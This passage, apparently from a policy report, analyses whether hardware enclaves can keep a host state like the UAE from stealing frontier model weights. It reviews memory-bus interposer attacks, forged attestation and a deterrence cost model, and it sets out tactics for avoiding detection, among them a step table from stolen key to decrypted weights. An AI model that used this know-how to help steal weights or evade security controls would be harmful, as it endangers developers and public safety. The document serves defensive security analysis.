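The results are not in dispute. Intel and AMD thanked the researchers for reporting them and objected only that they do not promise that their enclaves protect against physical attacks. The claim that computer hobbyists could carry out the attacks is weaker, because it is the TEE.fail team's own estimate, and the people who did carry them out were university specialists.

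Intel's integrity mode helps against the active attack. The processor stores a short check value with each block of memory, 29 bits long in Intel's 2026 description. A random change to the data passes the check only about once in hundreds of millions of tries. A cheap device that only redirects addresses can replay the data but not the check value. A device that replayed both is possible in theory but would be much harder to build. The check does nothing against TEE.fail, because that attack reads the data without changing it.

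The news report that Schneier quotes says TEE.fail defeated the latest protections of all three chipmakers, but what the attack achieved differed for each. On Intel's processors, Chuang and colleagues stole a key used to certify every enclave on the machine as genuine. On AMD's, they recovered signing keys that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, was using inside a protected virtual machine. AMD's newest chips can hide ciphertext from a malicious hypervisor, but that feature doesn't protect the memory bus. The researchers do not report extracting AMD's own attestation key. With Nvidia, they bypassed a check that depends on the CPU but did not extract the GPU's own secrets.

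### One stolen key, any number of reports

Stealing the key behind Intel's attestation does more damage than reading one enclave. Every Intel server with SGX or TDX relies on a small Intel-signed enclave to vouch for the keys that sign attestation reports. The enclave does this with a long-term key that Intel certifies as belonging to that processor. *TEE Anchor* points out that Intel's design holds such keys in main memory, so they cross the memory bus like other data.

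Once they had the long-term key, the TEE.fail researchers could create and certify their own signing keys. They used these keys to sign reports describing enclaves that did not exist, which they could do on any computer. A program checking one of these reports would trace it back to Intel and find nothing wrong.

Chuang and colleagues took the key from a machine with the status "UpToDate", which Intel's system gives to processors with every security update installed. They believe theirs is the first complete extraction of an attestation key from a TDX machine with that status. A developer who withholds keys from outdated servers, the right response to StackWarp and similar flaws, would have accepted this one.

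The researchers also attacked products in use. One was BuilderNet, which uses TDX to assemble blocks of transactions for Ethereum and handles millions of dollars a month. They showed that a malicious operator could extract its configuration secrets and trade ahead of users without being detected. Blockchain projects often let anyone join with a machine that passes attestation, wherever it is, and a data center in Abu Dhabi would be less open. But these projects use enclaves to avoid trusting whoever runs the machine, as a model developer there would.

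The researchers took a different route into Secret, a blockchain that runs contracts on private data and had a market value of $57 million. All its validating machines share one master key, which each keeps in an SGX enclave. The researchers obtained the master key by reading a private key directly from the enclave on one machine. They could have used a forged report to ask for the master key, but they wanted to show that better protection for Intel's attestation key would not have solved the problem, since an interposer can reach other secrets too.

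### Passing Nvidia's check without an enclave

The experiment closest to the Abu Dhabi case involved dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running ordinary applications in TDX virtual machines. An application that uses a protected GPU depends on two attestation reports, one for the CPU and one for the GPU. Chuang and colleagues forged the CPU report with the stolen Intel key and presented a report from an Nvidia chip in a different computer as their own GPU's.

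The researchers ran two applications with no enclave protecting the work, and both passed attestation. One hosts programming notebooks and the other is a front end for a language model. A user who checked the attestation before typing a prompt would have believed that nobody else could read it.

TEE.fail used a genuine attestation report from a GPU in another machine, without extracting the GPU's attestation key. Gu and colleagues found that an Nvidia chip derives this key from a secret that Nvidia fuses into it. The protected virtual machine that should have tied the GPU to the CPU did not exist. Nvidia's goal, stated in its white paper, was that interposers on main memory could not leak data or code, but on an Intel server, one leaked the key on which Nvidia's arrangement relied.

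None of the three studies read a model's weights from GPU memory, and none reported reading them from CPU memory, although the weights pass through it on the way to the GPU. The dstack test shows that an operator could have read users' prompts, but not that a thief could take a proprietary model, since the operator of that machine already had whatever was running on it.

GPU memory is probably harder to tap, because these interposers fit between a memory module and its slot, while a data-center GPU's memory is inside the chip's package. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding how models are laid out in GPU memory, does consider an attacker who taps the link between CPU and GPU or reads the GPU's memory directly. It notes that software usually stores weights in large unbroken regions and reads them in a predictable order, which would help an attacker who had only the raw bytes. The paper treats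 confidential computing as a defense against this attacker, though it reduces speed somewhat. Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory, but none of the three studies tested whether the ciphertext repeats as Intel's does.

The dictionary method also works poorly on weights, even in the CPU's memory. A 128-bit block holds eight 16-bit weights, and the same eight will seldom appear together twice, so a watcher who sees the block once has nothing to compare it with. This is an inference from how the method works, and it may be too optimistic, because HyperTheft, a 2024 attack, extracted model weights through ciphertext side channels. An active attack such as Battering RAM would not need a dictionary, because it makes the processor do the decrypting. So far, Battering RAM has worked on DDR4 servers, a generation older than the ones a developer would probably choose for its newest model.

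### From a forged report to the model weights

The easier target is the key that decrypts the weights, because the developer's service sends it to any machine that passes the checks. The researchers did not steal a model this way in any of the studies. The table separates what they showed from the further steps needed for the attack to work on a server with an Intel CPU.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
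| The host copies the encrypted weights | The design allows for this, since the developer ships the file to the building |
| The host extracts the attestation key from one server | TEE.fail did this on an Intel server |
| The host signs a report that contains the approved software's fingerprint, the key service's random number and a public key the host has made | TEE.fail signed reports with arbitrary contents, though not for a service that guards weights |
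| The host adds a report from a real GPU | TEE.fail did this against dstack |
| The key service encrypts the weights' key with the host's public key and sends it | Inference |
| The host decrypts the weights on a computer of its own | Inference, but no enclave is left to prevent it |

A forged report meets every condition that the key service checks. Requiring a fresh GPU report would not help much, since the host has many working GPUs that can produce one. Asad and Grunseid write that the weights on a Blackwell server stay protected from the CPU to the GPU, but that is true only if the CPU's report is accurate.

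A developer can add conditions that make the forgery harder to use. *TEE Anchor* notes that the manufacturer's certificate ties a stolen key to the processor it came from. A key service with a list of accepted processors can therefore refuse a forged report signed with a key from any other processor, but not one that the building's owner signs with a key from a listed server. The service could also refuse any request that arrives when no server is due to start. The host would then have to make its request look like an ordinary restart, which it can do by cutting the power.

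The attack on Secret suggests that an attacker could reach the weights without forging a report. When an approved enclave starts, it creates a temporary private key to receive the weights' key, and it handles both keys in the CPU's memory. An interposer on that server might capture one of them as it crosses the bus. The enclave uses the temporary key only once per start, so the attacker may get only one chance, though TEE.fail recovered Intel's key from a single signing operation. This route, which is also an inference, matters most for servers with AMD processors, where TEE.fail took secrets from inside a virtual machine but did not forge reports.

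It is unknown how much of this applies to the systems announced for Abu Dhabi. All three studies attacked Intel and AMD processors, while the GB300 systems use Nvidia's Grace, an Arm processor. *TEE Anchor* could test Arm's own enclave design only in an emulator, because no production hardware was available when the paper was written in 2026. Nvidia might protect Grace with a different design, so this doesn't establish what the chip can do. But if researchers have had no Arm server enclave to put an interposer on, the lack of a published attack is not evidence that one would fail.

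### What researchers added in 2026

The most important new way to forge an attestation report in 2026 was a software attack. The attack in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* recovers the secret behind AMD's attestation keys on EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. A host can then sign a report that lists any firmware version, including one the processor is not running.

The attacker needs full control of the host's software and firmware but does not have to open the server. The researchers told AMD about the first part of the attack in January 2026 and the second in April, and they have published the code. On Milan servers, a host state could therefore reach the third step of the table without an interposer. Fabricked and Mior also led to forged reports on AMD processors, and AMD issued updates against Fabricked. A developer can avoid the Milan attack by refusing to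 send keys to Milan servers, but avoiding TEE.fail the same way would mean giving up every current Intel server.

*UncoreBleed* is a software attack on Intel's SGX that uses the processor's performance counters to track an enclave's memory use. It recovered an RSA private key from a single decryption despite the most advanced software defense available for SGX. An enclave that receives the weights' key in the way described earlier also performs a single private-key decryption. However, a large model would normally run under TDX rather than SGX.

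Attack research on GPUs lags behind that on CPUs. *GPUBreach* (2026) gains higher privileges on an ordinary GPU with Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighboring cells. That does not amount to reading the memory of a GPU in confidential mode. None of the 2026 papers described here put an interposer on a GPU's memory or on a Grace system.

The interposer attacks remain possible on current servers. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update can change how its existing processors encrypt memory, and the researchers expect the method to work for the foreseeable future.

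There is no public account of a criminal or a government using an interposer against a working data center, and the only known demonstrations are by the researchers themselves. The lack of public accounts is weak evidence that nobody has done it, because a passive interposer changes nothing in memory and a forged attestation report passes the check that should detect the attack. If a developer's weights were stolen this way in Abu Dhabi, its records would show a normal attestation followed by a normal release of the key.

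## How much cost and risk of detection remains for the host

An interposer that costs under $1,000 is cheap for any government, but the device is only one part of what a theft costs. A host state that wants to take the weights and keep the theft secret comes out ahead, on average, if

s·V > F/n + m + p·L

As before, V is the value of the weights to the host, p is the chance of detection, and L is the loss that follows detection. This version adds s, the chance that the attempt succeeds, and splits the direct cost into F and m. F is the fixed cost of the laboratory, the specialists and their research, without which the host could not attack at all, and n is the number of operations that share it. The cost of one more operation is m.

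An enclave raises the host's costs if it increases any term on the right-hand side, but whether that could change the host's decision depends on which term increases.

### A worked example

The figures here are illustrative, because nobody has published real ones. Suppose the weights are worth $500 million to the host, two and a half times the nearly $200 million that RAND cited in 2024 for training Google's Gemini Ultra. Suppose also that the host would lose $5 billion if caught. That would buy roughly 175,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, based on November 2025 press coverage that valued 35,000 of them at about $1 billion. Finally, suppose the host has spent $10 million on a capability it uses for ten operations, spends another $1 million on this operation, and is certain to succeed.

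- Expected gain: 1 × $500 million = $500 million
- Cost before any penalty: $10 million ÷ 10 + $1 million = $2 million
- Chance of detection at which the host breaks even: ($500 million − $2 million) ÷ $5 billion = 9.96 percent

The host is deterred only if the probability of detection, p, is above about 10 percent. If the host had paid $170,000 for its equipment instead of $1,000, this break-even point would be about 0.003 percentage points lower. One percentage point of detection risk deters this host as much as $50 million of extra expense, five times the whole budget of an OC4 operation.

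If the attempt has an 80 percent chance of success, the expected gain falls to $400 million and the break-even point to about 8 percent. The host risks detection whether or not it gets the weights, so an unreliable attack is easier to deter. In this example, a defense that makes one attempt in five fail deters the host as much as two extra percentage points of detection risk.

V and L matter far more than the cost of the attack. The table shows the chance of detection above which the theft is no longer worthwhile, assuming the attack is certain to succeed and leaving out F and m.

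| Value of the weights to the host | Loss of $1 billion | Loss of $5 billion | Loss of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10% | 2% | 0.5% |
| $500 million | 50% | 10% | 2.5% |
| $2 billion | No chance is high enough | 40% | 10% |

L, the host's loss, is easy to overstate. If Washington refuses to sell the host $5 billion worth of chips, the host keeps the $5 billion. It loses only what the chips would have earned above their price, plus any other business and goodwill lost with them. If that loss is $1 billion, the break-even point in the example rises from 10 to 50 percent.

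V is also smaller than it first appears because Emirati companies may be able to buy answers from the model running in Abu Dhabi. Owning the weights adds the ability to remove the model's safeguards, ask questions the developer cannot see, and keep using the model after a dispute with Washington. Those abilities might be worth a great deal to an intelligence service but very little to a bank.

The inequality assumes the host is a single decision-maker who weighs gains against losses. In many governments, the intelligence service would get the weights while another ministry lost the chips, so the service might ignore L. Abu Dhabi fits the assumption better than most places because its national security adviser also controls G42 and would bear the loss directly.

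### Whom cheap equipment helps

RAND's warning against pricing attacks by their full development cost concerns F/n, since a state that has already built a capability pays only m to use it again. States spend large sums building these capabilities. RAND cites at least $3.7 billion that the US Defense Department budgeted for cyber operations in 2020, another $2.6 billion for training, and an allegation that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million. The Gulf states are far richer than North Korea and could already afford an interposer at $170,000, before the price fell to $1,000.

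Most of the work behind TEE.fail has to be done only once. Chuang and colleagues had to adapt old logic analyzers, which record digital signals, to a kind of memory they were not made for, and learn how to steer the enclave's traffic past them. Attacking another server of the same type requires little of this work again, but it still requires a technician's visit and control of that server's operating system.

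An insider on a small budget may be limited by the price of equipment, so a lower price can make an attempt possible. Suppose a technician has $10,000 to spend, the ceiling for RAND's OC2 class, and a buyer willing to pay $2 million for the weights. The technician has a one-in-four chance of success and would count a prison sentence and a ruined career as a $5 million loss. With $1,000 of equipment, the break-even chance of detection is again about 10 percent. At $170,000 it would be 6.6 percent, but the technician could not afford the equipment.

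*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND paper, gives a general version of this result. In its framework, actors weigh the value of an AI capability against the cost of acquiring it, so as that cost falls, acquisition becomes worthwhile for more actors. The paper is about the falling cost of reproducing a capability, but the reasoning applies equally to stealing one.

The technician needs skill as well as equipment, although published instructions can make up for some lack of skill. The Battering RAM team released all the technical information needed to build its device, according to SecurityWeek's *Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Security Tech With $50 Device*. The technician would still need control of the server's software, and probably a buyer with a computing cluster, because one person cannot run a frontier model at home.

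Cheap devices may make the state harder to blame. An inspector who found $170,000 of specialized equipment in a rack would suspect an intelligence service, but a $50 circuit board could belong to anyone, and the host could arrest a technician and apologize. This is an inference, since no case is known, but it suggests that the attacks of 2025 reduced the host's risk more than its costs.

### What the researchers claim about stealth

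KU Leuven says that someone with physical access to the motherboard can carry out the Battering RAM attack "without leaving any trace", and gives maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as examples of how an attacker might get that access. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers think an attacker needs only brief access to the machine. Their examples are rogue cloud employees, data center technicians, law enforcement and tampering with memory modules in the factory or in transit. Schneier quotes a news report that calls TEE.fail a "three-minute attack".

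In experiments, the Battering RAM device gets past the startup checks, and the operating system cannot see it, but nobody reports testing whether technicians in a working data center would notice it. The extra circuit board is visible to anyone who opens the case and knows what a memory slot normally looks like.

The three-minute figure also leaves out preparation, which includes breaking into the operating system. The TEE.fail interposer has to send signals to a logic analyzer while the enclave runs, and instruments wired to an open server are harder to explain than a small board under a memory module. A state laboratory could presumably make the equipment smaller, and the example has already shown that the cost of doing so is unimportant.

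### Who would notice

Routine server failures are the host's best cover. A technician normally has to switch a server off to fit a device under a memory module, so the developer's records would show the server going offline for a few minutes. After the restart, the enclave passes attestation and receives its key again. A developer with thousands of servers in Abu Dhabi would see many such restarts, nearly all of them innocent. The host must also either remove the device, which means a second outage, or leave it where someone may find it.

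Staff from OpenAI or Oracle are most likely to notice that someone has opened a server, since they know which repairs they ordered and report to managers in another country. They would need a record of every repair to compare with what they see. Cameras help if someone checks the footage against that record and the operator keeps it outside the country, because the building's owner could lose or delete footage it stored itself. If the host has recruited the technician who carries out a genuine repair, the record and the footage will both look right, so the operator would need another employee beside the rack to catch any tampering.

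Random inspections work badly against a thief who needs only one server. Suppose a site has 10,000 servers and inspectors open 100 of them on one unannounced day each month. They have about a 3 percent chance of finding a device that stays in one server for three months, and about a 1 in 3,000 chance if it stays for a single day. Inspectors would do better to open every server that had restarted without a matching repair. The device may be gone by then, so they would have to rely on a broken seal or a scratch on the slot, which honest repairs also leave.

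A passive device like TEE.fail's leaves no evidence of tampering except the device itself. Once the host has the attestation key, it can remove the device, after which there is no tampering in the building to discover.

The host could disguise the key request it makes with a forged report as a restart by cutting power to the server whose identity it has stolen. The genuine server would then also request the key when it restarts. The host could block that second request for a minute so that the server has to try again. The log would then show two requests for one restart, and a dropped connection would explain the second. A developer who treated every repeated request as suspicious would catch this, but would also have to investigate every network fault in the building.

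The host's police can also enter openly under a pretext. They might use a warrant in a fraud case against another of the data center's customers to seal off the hall for an afternoon and let nobody watch. The developer would know about the search at once but would not know whether anyone had touched its servers. It could refuse keys to the whole hall until its own engineers had examined every machine, but this would punish the developer's customers as well as the host.

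Besides detection, p therefore depends on whether investigators can show that the host was responsible and whether Washington acts on that finding. In an illustrative case, staff notice something odd 40 percent of the time, investigators can attribute it to the host in half of those cases, and the US government imposes the full penalty in half of the cases that remain. The host then faces p = 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10 percent, which just reaches the threshold in the worked example. The July 2026 rule that removed conditions from Emirati chip purchases is a reason to set the last factor below 0.5.

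An enclave raises p, the first of these factors, by forcing the host to visit the rack. How much p rises depends on the people and records around that rack, and the companies in Abu Dhabi have published little about either. No one has measured p, so it could be 2 percent or 30 percent.

### Tampering before delivery

The checks inside the hall begin only after the servers arrive. SecurityWeek's list of likely attackers includes people who tamper with memory modules during manufacturing or shipping, and a host state has a convenient opportunity to do this when imported servers pass through its customs. If it installed a device at the airport, the hall's cameras would not have recorded it, and the seals that the operator's staff put on after delivery would be intact.

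The customs service would have to choose a shipment to tamper with before knowing which machines will hold valuable weights, or else tamper with many machines and give engineers more chances to find a device. Tampering would also accomplish only the hardware part of the attack. At Stargate UAE, the host would still have to break into the server's software over the network, where the operator's security team has its own logs and alarms.

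The operator can make tampering in transit harder without any new technology. It can seal crates at the factory and compare the seals on arrival, buy memory modules separately and fit them on site, and open a sample of servers before any weights reach them. Sampling is more useful at this stage than later, because any device added in transit must already be in place. If the host has tampered with 50 of 10,000 servers, inspectors who open 100 at random have about a 39 percent chance of finding one. The chance falls to 1 percent if the host has tampered with only one server.

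### What a delay is worth

An enclave may delay the host for weeks or months even if the host eventually defeats it, and the weights lose value in that time. The value of stolen weights to the host is their lead over open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights and which the host can download for free.

Closed models have only a short lead over open ones. In September 2026, Mozilla estimated it at about 4.4 months, in line with Epoch AI's estimate of four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. A newer comparison from December 3, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched the score of today's best open one. The lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model, and 177 days for Amazon Ergo, the best open model from an American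 company. It was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B when its weights came out and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, so it has varied without a clear trend. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lead longer.

Suppose open models lag by three months, and the value of the stolen weights falls in a straight line from $500 million to nothing over that time. If the host takes one month to get the weights, they are worth about $333 million, and the break-even chance of detection drops from 10 to 6.7 percent. After two months it drops to 3.3 percent. A site with weak inspections can therefore still deter the host if the theft takes long enough. If open models lag by six and a half months, a two-month delay lowers the break-even chance only to 6.9 percent.

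The longer lag is realistic for hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found for Epoch AI that GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's cyber index, matched the score of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The general lag may be growing too. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* gives an estimate of up to nine months for Chinese models, many of them open, if tighter limits on renting chips and copying other companies' models hold them back. A wider gap would make closed weights more tempting to steal, and an enclave would have to protect them for longer before they lost their value to a thief.

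These calculations assume that the delay starts when the weights arrive, but a competent host would start work earlier. AI chips last three to five years, while developers replace their leading models every few months. A host in Abu Dhabi can spend the first year learning to extract an attestation key from a server that holds an outdated model or none at all. When the newest model arrives, the only delay left is the wait for an opportunity to use the key. An enclave therefore delays the host most for the first model on each generation of hardware, and much less for later models. A developer gets more from the delay by sending its newest weights to newly designed servers first.

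Delaying the theft of a model helps when the harm depends on how early the host gets it. A commercial rival gains little from a model it gets three months late. Delay also helps with a model that is good at finding software flaws, but only if defenders use the time. If the developer gives browser and operating system makers access first, and they fix what the model finds within three months, a copy stolen in the fourth month will have fewer flaws left to find.

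One copy of the weights is enough when the host needs the model only once, or needs something from it that stays useful after the model is outdated. A single intrusion into an unpatched power grid takes one copy and a few days, and help with a weapon might too, if the model can provide it. The weights may also reveal how the developer designed the model, which would be useful to the host's own engineers long after open models had overtaken it. A host that passes the weights to another government, or loses them to a hacker, cannot limit how they are used afterward.

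The host's valuation of such a model is a poor guide to the danger. A copy worth $50 million to the host could do billions of dollars' worth of damage to other countries. The host would be easy to deter, since the break-even chance of detection is 1 percent when L is $5 billion. But a developer might still refuse to send the weights after multiplying the remaining chance of theft by the damage.

A developer can also create delay without an enclave by releasing each model abroad later than at home. If a model's lead lasts 93 days, Raschka's figure, a model that reached Abu Dhabi two months after its American release would have about a month of its lead left, and the prize in the example would be about $167 million from the day it arrived. Until then, Gulf customers could use the newest model from servers in the United States, but replies would be slower and their data would leave their home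 countries.

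## What advocates have asked for since the attacks

The most detailed demands published since the attacks call for two defenses against interposers. Developers would buy machines whose memory traffic is useless to an eavesdropper, and keep them where nobody can open them unobserved. If either defense worked against a host state, the claim that enclaves stop such a state would be credible again.

The requests come from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit of security specialists from AI companies, data center operators and government. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, published in March. It takes its goal from SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, which the task force wants AI companies to be able to reach by 2028 or 2029. The draft thanks OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief for their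 advice, but notes that this does not imply their endorsement.

Thiergart and colleagues identify two gaps in today's chips. Nvidia Blackwell relies on a CPU enclave rather than the GPU itself for memory isolation and code checks, and commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. The TEE.fail attack exploited both gaps five months before the draft, but none of the draft's 30 references covers the memory-bus attacks.

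### What the draft standard would do to an interposer

The draft's control specifications matter more than its summary because a buyer could copy them into a contract. They follow the numbering of a US government catalogue, and several relate to memory-bus attacks.

Accelerator-controlled isolation (SC-49) would give the most protection. An accelerator is a chip, such as a GPU, that does the heavy arithmetic. Under this control, the accelerator controls which parts of its memory the host computer can read, and not even an administrator can override it. The developer sends the weights encrypted. The accelerator cuts off the host's access before decrypting them, and encrypts its results before restoring access. The CPU therefore handles only ciphertext and never holds the key, so an interposer on its memory would record encrypted weights that the host already has.

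Under a related control (IA-3), the accelerator proves its identity to the developer without relying on the host. The key service could then ignore the CPU's attestation report, so a report forged with a stolen Intel key would be useless.

The host would still give the accelerator its work, so it could exploit the order in which permitted operations run. For example, one operation might copy a block of numbers and another might write results where the host can read them. Neither leaks anything alone, but a host that runs them in the right order could send itself the weights. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack. They suggest having the firmware check the order of tasks, as a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC does, or merging the work into a few large programs that someone has verified. They leave open whether either is practical for ordinary inference.

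Encrypting the links between accelerators (SC-8(1)), as Blackwell already does, would defeat a device on the cables that connect them. It would have no effect on a device under a CPU memory module, which is where the attacks of 2025 took place.

Tamper protection (SR-9), as worded, may not cover interposers, although it seems to address them directly. It applies to accelerators, wherever confidential data exists unencrypted, whereas the TEE.fail device sat outside the accelerator and read ciphertext. A developer who adopted tamper protection without accelerator-controlled isolation could therefore comply with SR-9 and remain open to the attack.

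The requirement is also hard to fail because each organization chooses its own mechanisms, and the response to tampering "may include" erasing the data. The draft requires FIPS 140-3 Level 3 certification for the encryption devices that connect facilities, but it sets no such level for the accelerators that hold the weights.

The acceptance test has a similar weakness. Before accepting a shipment, the buyer tests a sample of accelerators to confirm that the host cannot read isolated memory, the firmware rejects unsigned code and attestation produces valid proofs. An Intel server like those the TEE.fail team attacked would probably pass equivalent checks, since its attestation reports are valid and an attacker can use the stolen key to make more. A separate control is to X-ray and electrically test critical hardware before first use and periodically afterward, which could find an attacker's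 device if it is still in place.

Chipmakers have to design most of these features into the chip before manufacture. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether suitable accelerators will be available in time, and the GB300 systems for Abu Dhabi are already on sale.

### Rooms built to American intelligence standards

The draft's building requirements draw on ICD 705, the US intelligence community's standard for rooms that hold secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form one unbroken barrier without windows, and everyone enters through a double-door trap. Two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times. Shielded racks cut radio emissions by 100 decibels, to a ten-billionth of their power, so that nobody outside can reconstruct the computation from stray signals.

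A technician trying to sell the weights would find it very hard to fit an interposer in such a room. A host state would find it easier, because several of the safeguards depend on its cooperation. ICD 705 calls for a response to alarms within five minutes when secret material is stored in the open. In Abu Dhabi the responders would be Emirati police or guards subject to Emirati law. The draft also lets a company's own security officer certify the room, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether that gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. They also suspect that private vetting of staff is not enough and that companies may need government help. They ask about screening staff in international offices but do not discuss a site whose host government is the attacker.

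The draft is a poor fit for Stargate UAE because it bans all connections to outside networks and is meant mainly for a laboratory whose models do AI research, rather than one that sells answers to customers. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, had asked in a May 2025 talk, *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), whether companies could continue inference at SL5.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* reviews the common existing commercial standards for data centers that train frontier models and finds that they cover physical attacks and stray emissions too thinly to protect against a state attacker.

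*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, warns that developers will build many data centers outside the West, where they will be "especially vulnerable to attacks". It adds that security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the start, and that some cannot be added later. The first 200 megawatts of the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi are almost finished, so a stricter building standard could now affect only the later phases.

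### A data center designed around what it must not lose

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), published on August 4, addresses the use that the SL5 draft mostly sets aside. It describes a purpose-built facility that runs finished models and protects them against the most advanced states. RAND combines three techniques:

- Partitioning divides the system into compartments, so that the part handling customers' requests need not be the part holding the weights.
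- A data diode is a link that physically carries data in one direction only, such as an optical fiber with a light source at one end and a sensor at the other. An intruder who gets in through an inbound diode cannot pull anything back out through it.
- Formal verification is mathematical proof that the rules for passing messages between compartments work as intended.

All three target theft through software and networks, and none protects the wires between a processor and its memory. Restricted physical access to the facility protects against an interposer, but this is the protection a host state is best placed to break, since it can order the facility to grant access.

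RAND's published summary does not mention foreign sites or an attacker that governs the territory they are on. Restricting access would still be useful in Abu Dhabi. If almost nobody normally enters a data hall, the host has fewer people to recruit and would find it harder to pass off a visit as routine. This is an inference, and it suggests that the host's intrusion would be easier to detect, not that it would fail.

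RAND says that operators can build such centers today with proven technologies, but the center is still a proposal, and RAND recommends that they start detailed design and prototyping. The design gives up much flexibility because the software is fixed, connections are limited and few people may enter. Fixed software would burden a developer that replaces its leading model every few months or has to install an urgent firmware repair. RAND recommends these centers for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and says the constraints limit wider use. A gigawatt site that sells AI services to the public falls outside those recommended uses.

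In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026), Steve Comer of RAND and William Young reach a similar design using a method engineers developed to prevent accidents. As they describe it, a planner starts from the losses that must never happen and designs the system to avoid them, instead of listing threats and adding a control for each. Their design has fixed software, no networking, tight limits on what enters the building and very few people on site. They see limited promise in adding controls to a general-purpose data center, which is roughly what an enclave requirement for Abu Dhabi would do.

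Other designers also start with the physical security of the building. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, describes in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* how parties who distrust each other could check what AI hardware is computing. The design requires guards and inspections, and it never relies on seals or hardware signing keys as the only defense. It also doesn't let confidential data leave the monitored facility, even in encrypted form, whereas a developer who uses a data center in Abu Dhabi ships its encrypted weights abroad.

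### Repairs to the machine

The table lists the main hardware fixes, the progress on each, and what the host must be unable to do for each fix to work.

| Repair | Status | The host must be unable to |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory inside the chip's package, encrypted on Blackwell | Sold | Open the package and read the chip inside |
| Encryption across a whole rack (Nvidia Rubin) | Sold | Learn anything from the encrypted traffic |
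| Check values on main memory (Intel's integrity mode) | Sold | Replay the check values as well as the data (passive listening still works) |
| Encryption with freshness checks for server-sized memory | Proposed | Alter the last counter, inside the processor |
| Accelerator that shuts out its own CPU | Research design | Open the accelerator or extract its key |
| Enclosure that erases keys when opened | Sold for small key-storage devices, proposed for AI servers | Get inside before the erasure |
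| Secure weight module | Proposed | Open the module |
| Proof of location | Country-level checks ready in 2024, according to CNAS; checks for a single hall proposed | Answer from nearby with a stolen key |

Freshness checks would fix the weakness that all three 2025 attacks exploited. *YAVIN* (2026), a paper on computing inside memory chips, proposes an enclave in the memory as well as in the processor. The two enclaves share a secret state and authenticate what they send each other over the bus, which the design treats as untrusted.

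The more familiar method keeps a rising counter for every block of memory and feeds it into the encryption, so the same data never produces the same ciphertext twice. The processor has to protect the counters too, so it keeps counters for them, and so on up to one small block on its own chip.

An illustrative design shows how much overhead this protection adds. Suppose memory is divided into 64-byte blocks, each with a 7-byte counter and a 7-byte check value. Every eight counters, with a check value of their own, fill one more block. These additions take up about a quarter as much space as the data. The counters form seven layers outside the processor for a 512-megabyte enclave and eleven for a one-terabyte enclave. In the worst case, reading one block of the terabyte enclave takes eleven more reads to confirm that the block is current. The average is much lower because processors keep recently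 used counters on the chip, but the overhead helps explain why Intel gave up this protection when it enlarged its enclaves.

A processor maker might avoid most of that overhead. Weights do not change while a model answers requests, so one counter could cover the whole file. Attestation keys and the key that decrypts the weights need very little memory. Fully protecting a few hundred megabytes of secrets would therefore close the route that TEE.fail used, although customers' conversations would still be protected only by encryption whose output repeats. This is an inference from how the attacks work, and such a design would need new processors.

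A GPU's memory sits inside the chip's package, so there is no slot for an interposer. However, *CloakLM* warns that confidential computing protects data moving across the system but doesn't stop an attacker who has read the GPU's memory from reconstructing the model. It proposes scattering the weights in a secret order so that a raw copy would be scrambled. Encrypting GPU memory, as Blackwell does, reduces this danger, but a state laboratory that could open the package while the chip was running might still read data in the cores, where it has to be unencrypted.

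Nvidia's Rubin, the generation after the GB300, extends encryption across the rack. HotHardware reported in *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars* (August 2026) that Vera Rubin systems had begun shipping. VentureBeat lists 3.6 exaflops of inference for a Rubin rack and 1.44 for a GB300 rack, so buyers have a reason to switch besides security. But Intel's servers also encrypted their memory, so a developer would need to learn whether the same data at the same address on Rubin still yields the same ciphertext, and whether the GPU's protection still depends on the CPU.

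An enclosure that erases its keys when someone opens it would work better against a host state than a passive seal, because the host would lose the weights, whereas a seal would only leave evidence of tampering. Small devices that store keys are already sold with this protection. An AI rack is harder to enclose because it gives off a lot of heat and technicians have to replace failed parts. Each legitimate repair would erase the keys, so the developer would have to send new ones, and a host could use the repair as cover for tampering.

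*AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, suggests enclosing less hardware by using a secure weight module, a special-purpose device that keeps the weights in hardware custody. The module would be simpler than an ordinary GPU, and so perhaps easier to verify mathematically. RAND sketched a similar machine for SL5 in 2024. This proposal comes closest to restoring the assurance claim, because the host could attack only the module itself. The module's resistance to laboratory attacks would still need testing, and a host state could seize as many modules as it wanted for practice.

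Proof of location could use the same timed replies as CNAS's country-level checks, over much shorter distances. Light travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond through optical fiber, so a signal takes at least 0.2 milliseconds to reach a laboratory 20 kilometers away and return. A server 100 meters away can answer in about a thousandth of a millisecond, so a timing device in the data hall could tell the two apart if the chip's own delay varies little enough. This check would detect that a host had moved a server to its laboratory, but it would not detect an interposer. A host with a stolen key could also pass the check by putting the computer that holds the key in the same building, and the timing device would itself be on the host's territory.

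### Whether the wording has changed

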